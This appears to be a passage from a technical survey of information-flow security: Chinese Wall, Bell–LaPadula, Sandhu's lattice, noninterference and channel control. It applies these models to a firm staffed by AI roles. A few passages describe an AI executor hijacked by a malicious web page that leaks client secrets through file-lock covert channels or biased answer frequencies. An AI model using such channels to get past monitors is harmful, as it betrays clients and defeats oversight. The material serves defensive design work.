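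The last step in the table is permanent for company files, because reads are never removed from *N*. Capozucca and colleagues therefore proposed two forms of the read rule. The first grants a request only if the subject would keep all its write permissions. The second grants the request and revokes the permissions that conflict with it. If only the second form applies, the system can warn the user before going ahead. For example, an analyst halfway through a report on an oil company may prefer not to open the bank's file.

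The second matrix also makes the model easier to implement. Under the original rules, the system has to check a subject's history at every write and make sure that no read of another dataset occurs before the write finishes. With *W*, it can look up a permission it has already granted. Capozucca and colleagues suspected that the complexity of the original checks was one reason a Unix version of the policy did not use the \*-property.

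### What the 2024 proofs established

For most of the work, Capozucca and colleagues used {log}, pronounced "set log", a program that solves problems about finite sets. They gave it descriptions of the states and rules, and the properties that should hold in every state. For each rule and each property, {log} then searched for a case where the property held before the rule was applied and failed afterwards. If no such case exists and the property holds at the start, it holds in every reachable state, by the same induction as in the Basic Security Theorem.

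Capozucca and colleagues proved T1, T2 and T3 in this way. They also tried a weaker read rule that left all earlier write permissions in place. Using {log}, they found that this rule did not preserve the \*-property. A subject could keep its permission to write to one dataset after reading another, which reopens the leak through Bank-A's files.

T4 was harder because Brewer and Nash had not defined information flow. In their proof, they started with all the pairs of objects that some chain of accesses could connect, removed every pair that would violate the theorem, and observed that the remaining pairs satisfied it. This would be true under any write rule. Capozucca and colleagues wrote that Brewer and Nash "just jump to their desired conclusion".

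They replaced this argument with a definition adapted from Kessler's *On the Chinese Wall Model* (1992). Information can flow from the first object in a series to the last if a subject reads the first and later writes to the second, a subject reads the second and later writes to the third, and so on. Other permitted reads and writes may happen in between.

The order of events matters in this definition. A subject that loses permission to write to a file before it reads a secret cannot copy the secret into that file. If it loses permission after copying the secret, another subject may still read the copy and pass it on.

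Capozucca and colleagues proved T4 in two parts. They first used {log} to show that the \*-property holds in every reachable state and that the record of reads only grows. They then used Coq, a program that checks proofs step by step, to show by induction that these facts keep unsanitized information in its own dataset along a chain of any length. The Coq proof assumes the {log} results, so neither program checked the whole argument.

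T4 covers flows between objects, but the policy is meant to limit what a subject learns. Capozucca and colleagues left for later work a check that no subject can receive information, even indirectly, from two competing datasets. That property seems to follow from T2 and T4, which they had already proved. By T4, any unsanitized information in a file came from that file's own dataset, and by T2, a subject can read only one dataset in each class.

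### Conflicts that do not fit into classes

By grouping companies into classes, Brewer and Nash assume that if two companies each compete with a third, they also compete with each other. T. Y. Lin objected to this the year their paper appeared. Capozucca and colleagues illustrate his point with two readers who each have a conflict of interest with an author but none with each other. Gupta's *Chinese Wall Security Policy* (2009), a master's project that Lin supervised, uses the Cold War as an example. The United States and the United Kingdom were both in conflict with the Soviet Union, but a single class containing all three would put the two allies in conflict with each other.

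Gupta overstated the damage in concluding that Brewer and Nash's theory "collapses". The read rule needs little change to meet the aim Lin set out in *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, that no two datasets in conflict should be on the same side of a wall. The system can keep a list of conflicting pairs and refuse access to an object if the object's company conflicts with any company whose files the subject has already read.

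The staffing theorem does need to change. If five companies form a ring in which each competes only with its two neighbours, one analyst can serve at most two of them without a conflict, so the firm needs at least three analysts. T3 applied to groups of mutual competitors would suggest that two are enough, because the largest such group has two members.

### Letting the walls move

Kessler used a changing conflict relation to loosen the write rule. In the oil example, his approach would let User-A write to Bank-A's files after reading Oil Company-A's. Because Bank-A's files might then contain Oil Company-A's secrets, the system would have to treat Bank-A as in conflict with Oil Company-B from then on. Kessler proved that in his model a subject can never obtain sensitive information from two objects in conflict with each other.

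This approach needs Lin's more general relation because Bank-A would now conflict with Oil Company-B, and Oil Company-B with Oil Company-A, but Bank-A would not conflict with Oil Company-A. User-B, who has read Oil Company-B's files, would also lose access to Bank-A's files because of something User-A did. Capozucca and colleagues noted that their proof would not carry over directly to a model that revokes read permissions, because the proof relies on the record of reads only growing.

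Sharifi proved that under any "least-restrictive" enforcement of the Chinese Wall policy, one subject's reads and writes can limit what another may do later. He called enforcement least-restrictive if the system can reach every state that does not violate the policy and no state that does. His own version tracks which datasets' information has reached each subject and object, so it can allow many harmless writes that Brewer and Nash forbid.

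In the advisory firm, an executor might copy client A's details into a shared file, by mistake or because it followed instructions on a web page. Every role working for client B would then lose access to that file.

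## Whether fixed labels can express a Chinese Wall

Brewer and Nash borrowed Bell and LaPadula's vocabulary but said the Bell–LaPadula model could not express their Chinese Wall policy. Three years later, Ravi Sandhu argued that it could. The answer matters in practice to the advisory firm because comparing two labels is a simple check, and with fixed labels one short proof covers chains of reads and writes of any length. The Chinese Wall rules instead need a record of what each subject has read.

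### The translation into 27 combinations

Brewer and Nash first translated the wall into Bell–LaPadula labels as faithfully as they could. Their example has nine companies in three conflict-of-interest classes. Companies 1, 4 and 7 compete with one another, as do 2, 5 and 8, and 3, 6 and 9. They assign each company a category and use category 0 for sanitized information. Unsanitized objects have a higher classification than sanitized ones and carry two categories, their own company's and 0.

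Each subject is assigned at the outset clearance for both classifications, category 0 and one company from each class. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible combinations, from {0, 1, 2, 3} to {0, 7, 8, 9}. In Brewer and Nash's example, User-A gets companies 1, 2 and 3, User-B gets 4, 6 and 8, and User-C gets 5, 7 and 9. Together they cover all nine companies, which by theorem T3 requires at least three users.

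Bell and LaPadula's rules then seem to work. User-A can read about companies 1, 2 and 3 but none of their competitors. For writing, Brewer and Nash used the older form of the \*-property, which requires the categories of the object a subject writes to include those of every object it reads. A file on company 1 has the categories {0, 1}, so its contents can pass only to other files on company 1, while sanitized information can go anywhere. T4 describes the same confinement.

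### The sick colleague and the lost choice

Suppose User-B falls ill and management wants User-A to take over company 8. User-A's set would have to change from {0, 1, 2, 3} to {0, 1, 8, 3}. Companies 2 and 8 compete, so the change is safe only if User-A has never opened company 2's files. His label permits him to open them but doesn't record whether he has. The rest of the Bell–LaPadula state lists only the files he has open now and the accesses he is permitted, so it doesn't show what he opened in the past either.

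The translation also removes the analyst's freedom to choose. On his first day User-A has read nothing, so the Chinese Wall policy would let him start with any of the nine companies, but under the translation he can't start with company 4. An administrator could restore the choice by giving every subject all ten categories, but User-A could then read about companies 1 and 4 together. Brewer and Nash concluded that Bell and LaPadula's model can express either the free choice or the mandatory rule, but not both.

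### One person and several programs

Brewer and Nash also wanted their policy to be compatible with Clark and Wilson's 1987 model of commercial data processing, which controls access by the combination of user, program and object. A firm might let all its analysts run a spreadsheet program without letting them use it on every client's files.

Brewer and Nash warned against treating each pair of a user and a program as a separate subject. Each pair would then have its own row in *N*, the record of past access. An analyst could open Oil Company-A's files in a spreadsheet and Oil Company-B's in a text editor, and the read rule would allow both requests because each row would show only one oil company. Brewer and Nash therefore made the user the subject and added separate checks on whether the user may run the program and whether the program may handle the object.

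Sandhu agreed that the read rule has to apply to the person. His objection was that Brewer and Nash had applied the write rule to the person as well, which is why a consultant with two clients could no longer write anything. He thought the write rule made sense only against programs, so he distinguished three things that Brewer and Nash had treated as one:

- A user is a human being with exactly one identity in the system.
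- A principal is one of the capacities in which a user can log in. Jane Doe, who works on projects Red and Blue, might log in as JDoe.Red or JDoe.Blue, with different rights each time.
- A subject is a running program. It belongs to one principal and, for simplicity, has all of that principal's rights.

The scheme depends on each user having a single identity. If Jane has two accounts, she can read one company's files from the first and a competitor's from the second. Brewer and Nash had warned about the same evasion using programs instead of accounts. Sandhu (1992) admitted in *A Lattice Interpretation of the Chinese Wall Policy*, the conference version of his argument, that many systems violate this requirement and that only administrative controls outside the computer can enforce it.

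### A lattice with one company per class

Sandhu's labels have one place for each conflict-of-interest class. Each place contains either the name of one company in that class or a mark for "none", written here as a dash. *The Chinese Wall Lattice*, a set of lecture slides by Sandhu, uses two classes, with Banks A and B in one and Oil Companies X and Y in the other. A file about Bank A and Oil Company X has the label [A, X], a file about Bank A alone has [A, –], and public information has [–, –]. No label of this form can contain both banks, because they share a place.

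Label *l* dominates label *m* if, in every place, the two agree or *m* has a dash. Two labels are compatible if, wherever they differ, one has a dash. The join of two compatible labels keeps every company named in either, so the join of [A, –] and [–, X] is [A, X].

Denning's assumptions require incompatible labels to have a join too, so Sandhu added one more label, SYSHIGH, which dominates all the others. It is the join of [A, –] and [B, –], and of any other incompatible pair. No subject ever receives this label, so nobody can read an object that has it. The complete lattice for the two classes has ten labels:

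| Companies named | Labels |
|---|---|
| Forbidden mixture | SYSHIGH |
| Two | [A, X], [A, Y], [B, X], [B, Y] |
| One | [A, –], [B, –], [–, X], [–, Y] |
| None | [–, –] |

The advisory firm's 16-label lattice could not mark a mixture of clients A and B as worse than a mixture of client A and the scoring criteria. Sandhu's lattice makes this distinction by labeling all forbidden mixtures SYSHIGH and giving harmless ones their own labels.

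For Brewer and Nash's nine companies, the same construction gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 labels plus SYSHIGH. Brewer and Nash's 27 combinations are the labels that have a company in every place, and they are immediately below SYSHIGH. The translation therefore placed every analyst near the top of the lattice on the first day, as if he had already made all his choices.

### Jane's rising label

Sandhu starts a new user at the bottom and lets the user's label rise, but never fall. The user has one principal at each label that the user's own label dominates. Jane's career at the consultancy might go like this:

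| Event | Jane's label | Labels at which she can log in |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the consultancy | [–, –] | [–, –] |
| Takes on Bank A | [A, –] | [–, –], [A, –] |
| Takes on Oil Company X | [A, X] | [–, –], [A, –], [–, X], [A, X] |
| Asks for Bank B's files | [A, X] | No change, because the system refuses |

The last request fails because the join of [A, X] and [B, –] is SYSHIGH. If Jane had taken on Bank B first, the system would have refused her Bank A instead, so she keeps her free choice between the two banks.

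Only Jane's label as a user changes. Each principal has a fixed label, and every program keeps its principal's label for as long as it runs. Sandhu left open who raises Jane's label. She might state what she wants to read when she logs in, and the system would then create a suitable principal. Or her manager might assign her clients, and so in effect raise her label.

A rising label also solves the problem of the sick colleague. If User-A's label is [1, –, 3], he has read nothing in company 8's class and can take over the work on company 8. If his label is [1, 2, 3], he has already read another company's information in that class, so the system refuses. Brewer and Nash's record starts empty for everyone, but Sandhu would give a consultant who had seen a company's information elsewhere a starting label that reflects it.

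### Writing for two clients

Sandhu applied Bell and LaPadula's two rules to the programs. When Jane logs in at [A, –], her programs can read public files and both read and write Bank A's files. They can't write to public files or to Oil Company X's files. She logs in at [–, X] to update the oil company's files and at [–, –] to post a public notice.

The \*-property also permits writing upward, so a program at [–, –] could add text to Bank B's files without being able to read them. Sandhu noted that a system can forbid this by requiring a program to write only at its own label. The stricter rule seems better here because Jane, who knows Bank A's secrets, could otherwise put them in its competitor's files.

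Suppose Jane wants to compare the bank with the oil company. A program at [A, X] can read both sets of files and save the comparison under that label. Brewer and Nash's model did not provide for such a file. But as Sharifi pointed out, the program can't write to either client's own files, because its label is above theirs. Jane could read the comparison, log in again at [A, –] and type her conclusions into Bank A's files from memory. The system can't check what she types, so it relies on her to leave out the oil company's secrets.

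Jane's programs are untrusted, so they must not be able to do everything she can do. The scheme assumes that programs running at different labels share only labelled files. But Jane might copy a paragraph in an editor running at [A, –] and still have the text on the clipboard when she opens the editor at [–, X]. Even with the monitor checking and approving every file access, a Trojan horse in the editor could paste the text into the oil company's files, where a consultant who also advises Bank B might read it.

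Sandhu's lattice solves one of the firm's problems. Under Brewer and Nash's rules, the evaluator could not write anything after reading client A's plan and the scoring criteria. If each label has one position for clients and another for the criteria, the evaluator can run at [client A, criteria] and save its review there. The planner, at [client A, –], still can't read the review.

A fresh session with an empty context suits the scheme because it carries nothing over from a session at another label. A session that loads notes from an earlier one is safe only if the notes are in a labelled file that the monitor checks. The firm must also choose what will fill Jane's role and carry the rising label, which is harder when all the sessions run on the same weights.

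### Fixed labels against recorded history

In his journal article of December 1992, Sandhu concluded that he had "refuted" Brewer and Nash's claim. In the conference version, published two months earlier, he used the word "disputed". He also conceded in a footnote to that version that the original Bell–LaPadula model is "inadequate to express the Chinese Wall policy". His own model requires separating users from their programs and allowing users' labels to rise.

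The concession settles most of the dispute. Brewer and Nash were right about labels fixed at the outset, and Sandhu was right that the policy fits a lattice as long as one label in the system records history. Jane's label is a compressed version of her row in *N*. It omits which files she opened and keeps only the company she chose in each class, which is all the read rule uses. Whether to call the result a Bell–LaPadula model is mostly a question of naming, since Bell and LaPadula's three properties neither forbid nor supply a rule that raises clearances.

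It does matter where the history is kept, though. Changing labels caused the trouble with System Z, and Sandhu argued that his scheme avoids that trouble because user labels only rise and object labels never change. His slides call the approach "dynamic creation of principals" in place of "dynamic labelling of subjects". Because the programs and files have fixed labels, the chain argument from Bell and LaPadula's model still holds.

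It also shows that programs cannot bring Jane information from both Bank A and Bank B, which T4 does not state. If they had, she would have read a file whose label dominates [A, –] and a file whose label dominates [B, –]. Jane's own label dominates the label of everything she has read, so it would dominate both. Only SYSHIGH does, and the system never lets her label rise that far. The argument covers anything programs copy, through any number of files, but not what other consultants retype from memory.

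The weak point is the raising of Jane's label. Capozucca and colleagues observed that Sandhu described this step only informally and gave no rules for how the system moves from one state to the next. The lattice has exact axioms, but an implementer has to work out how and when to raise the label.

Each label in Sandhu's scheme has one place per conflict-of-interest class, so the scheme is open to Lin's objection that two competitors of the same company need not compete with each other. The scheme does ensure that what one user reads and writes never reduces what another may do. But Sharifi's theorem on least-restrictive enforcement shows that any scheme with this independence must refuse some harmless accesses.

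## The case for judging by influence: noninterference

Bell and LaPadula, Brewer and Nash, and Sandhu all wrote rules about which reads and writes a system should permit. Another approach is to ask what one party can find out about another. By this test, the barrier between clients A and B holds if a change in A's merger plans would not change anything that people working for B see, regardless of the rules the system uses.

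In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992), Rushby gave two reasons for dissatisfaction with access rules. The rules describe a mechanism for enforcing security, so they offer no guidance where that mechanism falls short. A designer can also follow the rules while defeating their purpose, as McLean showed with System Z. Defenders of the rules answered that an implementation must represent the model faithfully, but Rushby pointed out that they never formally defined faithful representation.

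Access rules also miss some leaks altogether, because one program can inform another without any forbidden read or write.

### Covert channels

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers the case of a customer who gives confidential data to a service program and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Some leaks are ordinary writes, such as saving the data in the owner's directory or sending him a message. Others are less obvious, such as encoding a few bits in the amount the program charges, since the owner must see the bill.

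File locks allow a faster leak. Suppose the system refuses to open a file that another program already has open, and the service may read a file that the service's owner may write. The service opens the file to send a 1 and leaves it closed to send a 0. The owner reads the bit by trying to open the file and seeing whether he gets an error. If they use two more files to signal when each side is ready, the service can send a stream of bits. Bell and LaPadula's rules permit all of these accesses, because the service only reads downward and the owner only writes at his own level.

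The service can also vary how heavily it uses the disk while another program measures how much the machine slows down. This channel is noisy, but Lampson observed that a suitable code will get the message through reliably however small the slowdown is, as long as it is not zero.

Lampson reserved the term "covert channel" for paths not meant to carry information, such as the load on the machine. He classed file locks as a misuse of storage, but later writers commonly call these covert channels too. Shmatikov explains in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* that a timing channel conveys information through when something happens rather than what happens.

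Lampson proposed letting the customer decide everything the service feeds into such channels. The operating system would enforce the customer's choice, if necessary by slowing the service down or making pointless disk accesses. Because this could be expensive, he suggested that a customer who can accept some leakage could instead limit how much each channel can carry.

The advisory firm could have the same problem with a shared template for client letters. If client A's executor holds the template open, client B's executor gets an error. If A's executor were following instructions from a malicious web page, it could use these errors to send A's plans to B's executor one bit at a time.

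### Implicit flows

Information can also leak inside a single program. An implicit flow is information passed by which branch a program takes, with no copying of the secret value. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, gave this example, in which *x* is either 0 or 1:

```
y := 1
if x = 0 then y := 0
```

When the program ends, *y* equals *x*, although no statement copies *x* into *y*. If *x* is 1, the program skips the assignment in the second line, and the unchanged value of *y* still reveals *x*.

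A monitor that checks only executed assignments will miss this. J. S. Fenton proposed a machine that also labels the program counter, which marks the program's place in its instructions. When the program enters a branch that depends on *x*, the counter's label rises to its join with the label of *x*. Until the branch ends, the machine blocks assignments to any variable whose label does not dominate the counter's. According to Denning, Fenton proved that this prevents all implicit flows as long as the variables' labels are fixed.

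Labels that rise with a variable's contents are less safe. Fenton showed this with another program, in which *a* is secret and *b* and *c* start with the lowest label:

```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

| Secret *a* | After the second line | After the third line |
|---|---|---|
| true | *c* is false, with the lowest label | *b* is true, with the lowest label |
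| false | *c* is true, with the label of *a* | *b* is false, with the lowest label |

In both cases *b* ends up equal to *a* but keeps the lowest label. The machine raises the label of *c* only when it carries out the assignment, and whether it does so depends on the secret. Denning found that ADEPT-50, the time-sharing system with changing labels, had the same flaw when two processes each ran part of such a program. She solved this by analysing the program beforehand and raising the label of *c* at the end of the branch whether or not the assignment took place.

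Labels on files have this weakness too, because a missing file can reveal information but can't carry a label. Suppose the firm's planner reads client A's merger plans and saves a warning note only if the takeover is hostile. The note gets a restricted label. But if a role working for client B can see that there is no note, it learns that the takeover is friendly.

Denning and Denning preferred to check a program before it ran. No such check can be exact, because an exact check could also decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which is impossible. Their compiler therefore rejects any program whose text specifies a forbidden flow, even if that flow can never happen. If *z* may not flow into *y*, it rejects "if *x* = 0 then if *x* ≠ 0 then *y* := *z*", although the assignment can never run.

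### Deleting what the observer should not notice

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, distinguished a policy, which states what security requires, from a model, which describes what a system does. Earlier writers had combined them. With the two separated, verification means proving that the model satisfies the policy. Their policies state that one group of users does not interfere with another, meaning that nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

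Goguen and Meseguer also rejected trusted processes, such as the trusted subjects that the Bell–LaPadula model exempts from the \*-property, because they thought it unnecessarily dangerous to let a program act without restriction. They wanted designers to state exactly how each such program may affect the rest of the system and then prove that it does no more.

Rushby's version of the definition starts with a machine. It has a set of states with an initial state *s*₀, a set of actions and a set of outputs. Three functions describe how it behaves:

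- *step*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows when the machine performs action *a* in state *s*.
- *output*(*s*, *a*) is the result that action *a* returns in state *s*.
- *run*(*s*, α) is the state the machine reaches from *s* after the whole sequence of actions α.

Every action *a* belongs to a security domain, written *dom*(*a*). In the firm, each role could be a domain. The policy is a relation between domains, where *u* ⇝ *v* means *u* may interfere with *v*. Every domain may interfere with itself.

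The function *purge*(α, *v*) deletes from the sequence α every action by a domain that may not interfere with *v*, and leaves the others in order. A system is secure if, for every sequence α and every action *a*,

*output*(*run*(*s*₀, α), *a*) = *output*(*run*(*s*₀, *purge*(α, *dom*(*a*))), *a*).

Rushby describes the final action *a* as an experiment in which its domain tries to learn about earlier actions. Under noninterference, the result would have been the same without the forbidden actions, so the experiment reveals nothing about them. Van der Meyden, in *Applications to Security*, gives an equivalent form in which any two sequences that are the same after purging the forbidden actions must look the same to the observer.

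The definition covers only secrets that enter the system through actions. *Noninterference and Nondeducibility*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, notes that the definition assumes that the initial state contains nothing sensitive and that users learn only from outputs.

### A ticket machine with two users

Suppose two users, High and Low, take numbered tickets from a machine. The policy allows Low to interfere with High, but not the reverse. Each has one action, *h* for High and *l* for Low, which takes a ticket and returns its number.

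In the leaking version, the machine keeps one counter for both users. In the secure version, its state is a pair (*m*, *n*), where *m* counts High's requests and *n* counts Low's. Action *l* adds 1 to *n* and returns the new *n*. Action *h* adds 1 to *m* and returns the new *m* + *n*, so High can still detect Low's requests.

Suppose Low takes a ticket, High takes two, and Low takes another. Purging High's requests gives a history in which Low takes two tickets in a row. Low's last ticket has these numbers:

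| Actions before Low's last request | One shared counter | Separate counters |
|---|---|---|
| *l*, *h*, *h* | 4 | 2 |
| *l* (after purging *h*, *h*) | 2 | 2 |

With the shared counter, Low can tell that High took two tickets, so High can send any number by taking that many. A monitor that checks only files would not detect this, because neither user opens one. With separate counters, Low's ticket number depends only on how many tickets Low has taken. The secure machine therefore passes the test for every possible history, because purging never changes Low's number.

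### The unwinding theorem

For a real system, nobody can try every sequence of actions. Goguen and Meseguer therefore developed the unwinding theorem, which replaces the condition on sequences with conditions on single actions. In Rushby's version, the person doing the proof chooses, for each domain *u*, which states look the same to it. This relation, written *s* ~*u* *t*, must be an equivalence relation, so it divides the states into groups that *u* cannot tell apart. The system is secure if it meets three conditions:

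1. **Output consistency.** If two states look the same to the domain that performs *a*, then *a* returns the same output in both.
2. **Step consistency.** If two states look the same to *u*, they still look the same to *u* after the same action in each.
3. **Local respect for the policy.** If the domain that performs *a* may not interfere with *u*, the states before and after *a* look the same to *u*.

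The proof compares a full run with a purged run, starting from two states that look the same to *u*, and shows by induction that the final states also look the same to *u*. If there are no actions, there is nothing to prove. Suppose the claim holds for sequences of length *n*, and add one more action, *a*, at the start. If the domain of *a* may interfere with *u*, both runs perform *a*, and by step consistency the resulting states look the same to *u*. If it may not, only the full run performs *a*, and by local respect *u* sees no change. In both cases the states still look the same to *u*, so the claim applies to the remaining *n* actions. Starting both runs in *s*₀ and applying output consistency then shows that the system meets the definition of security.

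In the secure ticket machine, two states look the same to Low if they have the same *n*. High's requests do not change *n*, so the machine meets all three conditions. With the shared counter, no relation can meet them all. Output consistency requires states with different counts to look different to Low, because they give Low different tickets. But every request by High changes the count, and local respect requires the states before and after that request to look the same to Low.

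Rushby also proved that every system that is secure by this definition has a suitable relation. If a designer fails to find one, the system may still be secure, but a proof that none exists shows that the system leaks. The theorem also avoids McLean's criticism of the Basic Security Theorem, whose proof worked for any property. Here the induction depends on the content of the conditions, and the conclusion is about what users see.

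### Why access rules can still work

The unwinding theorem can also show when access rules are good enough. Rushby divides the machine's state into named objects, each with a value. For each domain, one set lists the objects it may observe and another lists those it may alter. For these lists to describe the system correctly, he needs three reference monitor assumptions:

1. The output of an action depends only on the values of objects its domain may observe.
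2. If an action changes an object, the new value depends only on the values of objects its domain may observe.
3. An action changes an object only if its domain may alter that object.

The requirements of Anderson's panel concerned how the monitor itself is built, whereas Rushby's assumptions concern how programs use data.

The access rights must also fit the policy. If *u* may interfere with *v*, then *v* must be able to observe every object that *u* can observe. If *u* may alter an object that *v* may observe, then *u* must be allowed to interfere with *v*. Rushby proved that a system that meets these two conditions and the three assumptions satisfies noninterference. In the proof, two states look the same to a domain if every object it may observe has the same value in both.

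With fixed labels, Bell and LaPadula's simple security property and \*-property ensure that the access rights fit the policy, so they guarantee noninterference if the reference monitor assumptions hold. Those assumptions rule out McLean's trick of reversing the meanings of reading and writing, and the fixed labels rule out System Z. Rushby also showed that labels can express any transitive policy, meaning one in which *u* ⇝ *v* and *v* ⇝ *w* always imply *u* ⇝ *w*.

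Lampson's file-lock leak shows what the assumptions add. If the model treats only the files' contents as objects, the owner's error message depends on something he is not listed as observing, so the first assumption fails. If the designer adds the lock as an object, the service can alter something the owner can observe, even though the policy forbids it to interfere with him. The proof fails in both cases. But if the model's outputs omit response times, the designer can complete the proof and still miss a timing channel.

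In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean noticed that researchers held inconsistent beliefs about Bell and LaPadula's model and noninterference. Many thought the two were equivalent. Many also thought that a system proved to satisfy noninterference needed no separate search for covert channels, but nobody believed this of a system that followed Bell and LaPadula. McLean explained that their model does not define "read" and "write", so whether it is equivalent to noninterference depends on how an analyst applies these words to a real system.

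On the usual interpretation, noninterference is sometimes more lenient than Bell–LaPadula. It lets an unclassified user order the system to copy a secret file into a top-secret one, as long as the user sees neither. But it is often stricter, because it forbids secret activity from having any influence on public messages. McLean pointed out that most systems allow some influence, such as in reports of how much storage is free, because removing it would make the system too slow.

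### Outputs that vary by chance

The definition so far assumes that a given history always produces the same output. A language model usually samples its output at random, so two runs on the same context can give different answers. A difference between two runs therefore doesn't prove that a secret influenced either of them.

David Sutherland's nondeducibility requires only that low-level users, whatever they observe, cannot rule out any possible sequence of high-level inputs. Purdue University's example is a cipher that adds a random string to a secret message, bit by bit, and sends the result to a low-level user. Any result could have come from any message, so the cipher satisfies nondeducibility. It fails noninterference because changing the message while keeping the same random string changes the result.

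Nondeducibility is weak because a system can satisfy it while leaking most of a message. If 99 per cent of the bits in the cipher's random string are 0, the cipher sends almost the whole message unchanged. The low-level user still cannot rule out any message, so the system satisfies nondeducibility.

McLean objected that nondeducibility detects shared information but not which way it flowed. If a low-level observation *L* rules out a high-level input *H*, then *H* also rules out *L*, so the definition cannot distinguish a leak from a permitted flow upward. In his example, a low-level user chooses a number, and the system shows it to a high-level user, who must choose a different one. The low-level number rules out one high-level choice, so the system fails nondeducibility even though information has flowed only upward. Sutherland's definition has to exclude systems that restrict which inputs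 a user may give to avoid this result.

Another of McLean's criticisms also applies to noninterference. Both definitions protect only high-level inputs, but some secrets are outputs that a system creates from public data. A program might turn a public number into a secret cryptographic key and then display the key to everyone. The program passes both tests because no high-level user entered anything. Similarly, the firm's planner could read only public web pages, work out which company client A should buy, and publish the answer. McLean suggested counting the program itself as a high-level input if its results need protection.

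Daryl McCullough's generalized noninterference extends the original idea to systems that can produce different outputs from the same inputs. It is defined in terms of traces, which are ordered records of a system's inputs and outputs. If high-level inputs are added to or deleted from any possible trace, there must be a possible trace that has the altered inputs and otherwise differs only in its high-level outputs, so that the low-level user sees no change.

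Generalized noninterference also ignores how likely each trace is. McLean gave the example of a command that prints either an earlier high-level input or a random string. Anything it prints might be random, so the system satisfies the definition, but it is plainly insecure.

A smaller difference in probability can also reveal a secret. Suppose a role that has read client A's files answers the same yes-or-no question many times, each time in a fresh session. It answers "yes" 70 per cent of the time if A is planning a merger and 60 per cent of the time if A is not. Any sequence of answers is possible in either case, so the role satisfies nondeducibility and generalized noninterference.

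An outsider who collects 240 independent answers should expect about 168 "yes" answers (70 per cent) if there is a merger and 144 (60 per cent) if there is not. If he guesses that there is a merger whenever he counts more than 156, he will be wrong about 5 per cent of the time in each case. A smaller difference only means that he has to collect more answers, roughly 950 to distinguish 70 per cent from 65 per cent with the same error rates.

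Probabilistic noninterference rules this out by requiring that high-level activity leave the probabilities of low-level outputs unchanged. McLean proposed a condition of this kind, which he called the Flow Model. If *L*ₜ is what the low-level observer sees at time *t*, and *H*\* and *L*\* are the complete high-level and low-level histories before then, the condition is

*p*(*L*ₜ | *H*\*, *L*\*) = *p*(*L*ₜ | *L*\*).

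The role that answers "yes" 70 or 60 per cent of the time fails this condition. The cipher passes if each bit of the random string is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but fails if 99 per cent of the bits are 0. This is the right standard for a language model that samples its outputs, but it is very hard to meet because any change in the context may slightly change the probability of every answer.

Even so, a correlation does not always mean a leak. Suppose the firm's monitor copies each outgoing public message into a restricted log before sending it. The log and the message always agree, but only because both contain the same public text. McLean used a similar case to argue that a breach requires a causal connection as well as a statistical one. Accounting for the earlier low-level history may solve the problem here, but he left open whether it always does.

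### Programs that do not finish

A program can also reveal a secret by failing to finish. Hook (2007), in *Information Flow*, gives an example in which *h* is a secret true-or-false value and *l* is public:

```
l := false
while h do l := true
```

If *h* is false, the program skips the loop and ends with *l* false. If *h* is true, the program repeats the loop forever. An observer who knows whether the program has ended therefore knows *h*.

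Termination-insensitive noninterference ignores this leak. It compares two runs that start with the same public inputs and possibly different secrets, and requires the same public outputs only if both runs finish. Hook's program satisfies it, because *l* is false every time the program finishes. The weaker definition is convenient because a designer can use it without proving that every program halts, which no general method can do.

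A program whose only public behavior is whether it finishes reveals at most one bit per run. A program that also produces public output as it runs can reveal more. Denning and Denning described a program that repeatedly adds a secret number *x* to a running total and writes the number of rounds so far to a public file. The program stops when the total becomes too large for the machine to store. Dividing the largest number the machine can store by the last count in the file gives an estimate of *x*.

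Their basic compiler check would have accepted this program, because no branch in its text depends on the total. They proposed that the machine ignore such errors unless the programmer specifies how to handle them, in which case the compiler can check those instructions too. An AI role that refuses a request or runs out of time creates a similar problem, since whether it stops may depend on a file it has read.

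### Noninterference between the firm's roles

Noninterference lets the firm state some of its requirements without mentioning files. For example, roles working for client A must not interfere with roles working for client B, or vice versa. To cover timing, the firm must include response times among the outputs. It can also express integrity this way, by requiring that unknown web pages not interfere with the executor.

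The evaluator is harder to write a policy for. If the policy forbids the evaluator from interfering with the planner, the planner must receive what it would have received if the evaluator had never acted, so even a "pass" or "fail" breaks the rule. If the policy permits interference, the evaluator may send the planner all its scoring criteria. The firm wants the evaluator to influence the planner only through the trusted program that sends "pass" or "fail", and a policy with an intermediary like this needs a different definition of purge.

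## Information that may pass only through a named role

Organisations often want information to cross a barrier at only one point. A ministry may publish a secret paper once a release officer has edited it, and a company may send confidential data over a public network once a device has encrypted them. Such a policy is intransitive, meaning information may go from A to B and from B to C, but not directly from A to C. The advisory firm wants this policy for its pipeline, so that the executor acts only on plans the evaluator has reviewed. In symbols, the policy is planner ⇝ evaluator and evaluator ⇝ executor, but not planner ⇝ executor.

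Labels cannot express this policy. Rushby proved that any policy based on comparing labels is transitive, so if labels let plans reach the evaluator and reviewed plans reach the executor, they also let plans go straight to the executor.

### Encryption controllers and downgraders

Rushby called the general problem channel control. His main example is a controller that encrypts messages before they enter a network. A component called Red receives the plaintext. It sends the body of each message through an encryption device, Crypto, and the header through another component, Bypass, because the network's switches have to read the header. Another component, Black, joins the encrypted body to the plain header and sends out the result. Under the policy, information may go from Red to Black only through Crypto or Bypass.

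This arrangement reduces the number of components that engineers have to trust. *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (Eggert, Schnoor and colleagues, 2018) explains that they don't have to trust Red, which may contain a Trojan horse, or Black, which operates at a low security level. They do have to trust Crypto and Bypass, but these can be simple enough to verify. Bypass has to check each header's structure and content because a Trojan horse in Red could hide secrets there.

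Rushby's other example adds a downgrader to the military levels. Information may flow upward freely from unclassified to top secret, but downward only through the downgrader. Bell and LaPadula would have made the downgrader a trusted subject, exempt from the \*-property. A channel-control policy instead includes the downgrader as a party with its own permitted flows.

### Boebert and Kain's assured pipelines

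Boebert and Kain had already met this problem while working on the Secure Ada Target, a computer that Honeywell was designing to exceed the highest level of the US Department of Defense's evaluation criteria. In *A Practical Alternative to Hierarchical Integrity Policies* (1985), they described a subsystem that data must pass through to get from a particular source to a particular destination, which they called an assured pipeline.

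Their example is a labeller, a program that prints a document's classification at the top and bottom of each page. To show that the pipeline is secure, a designer has to prove three things:

1. No data can bypass the labeller.
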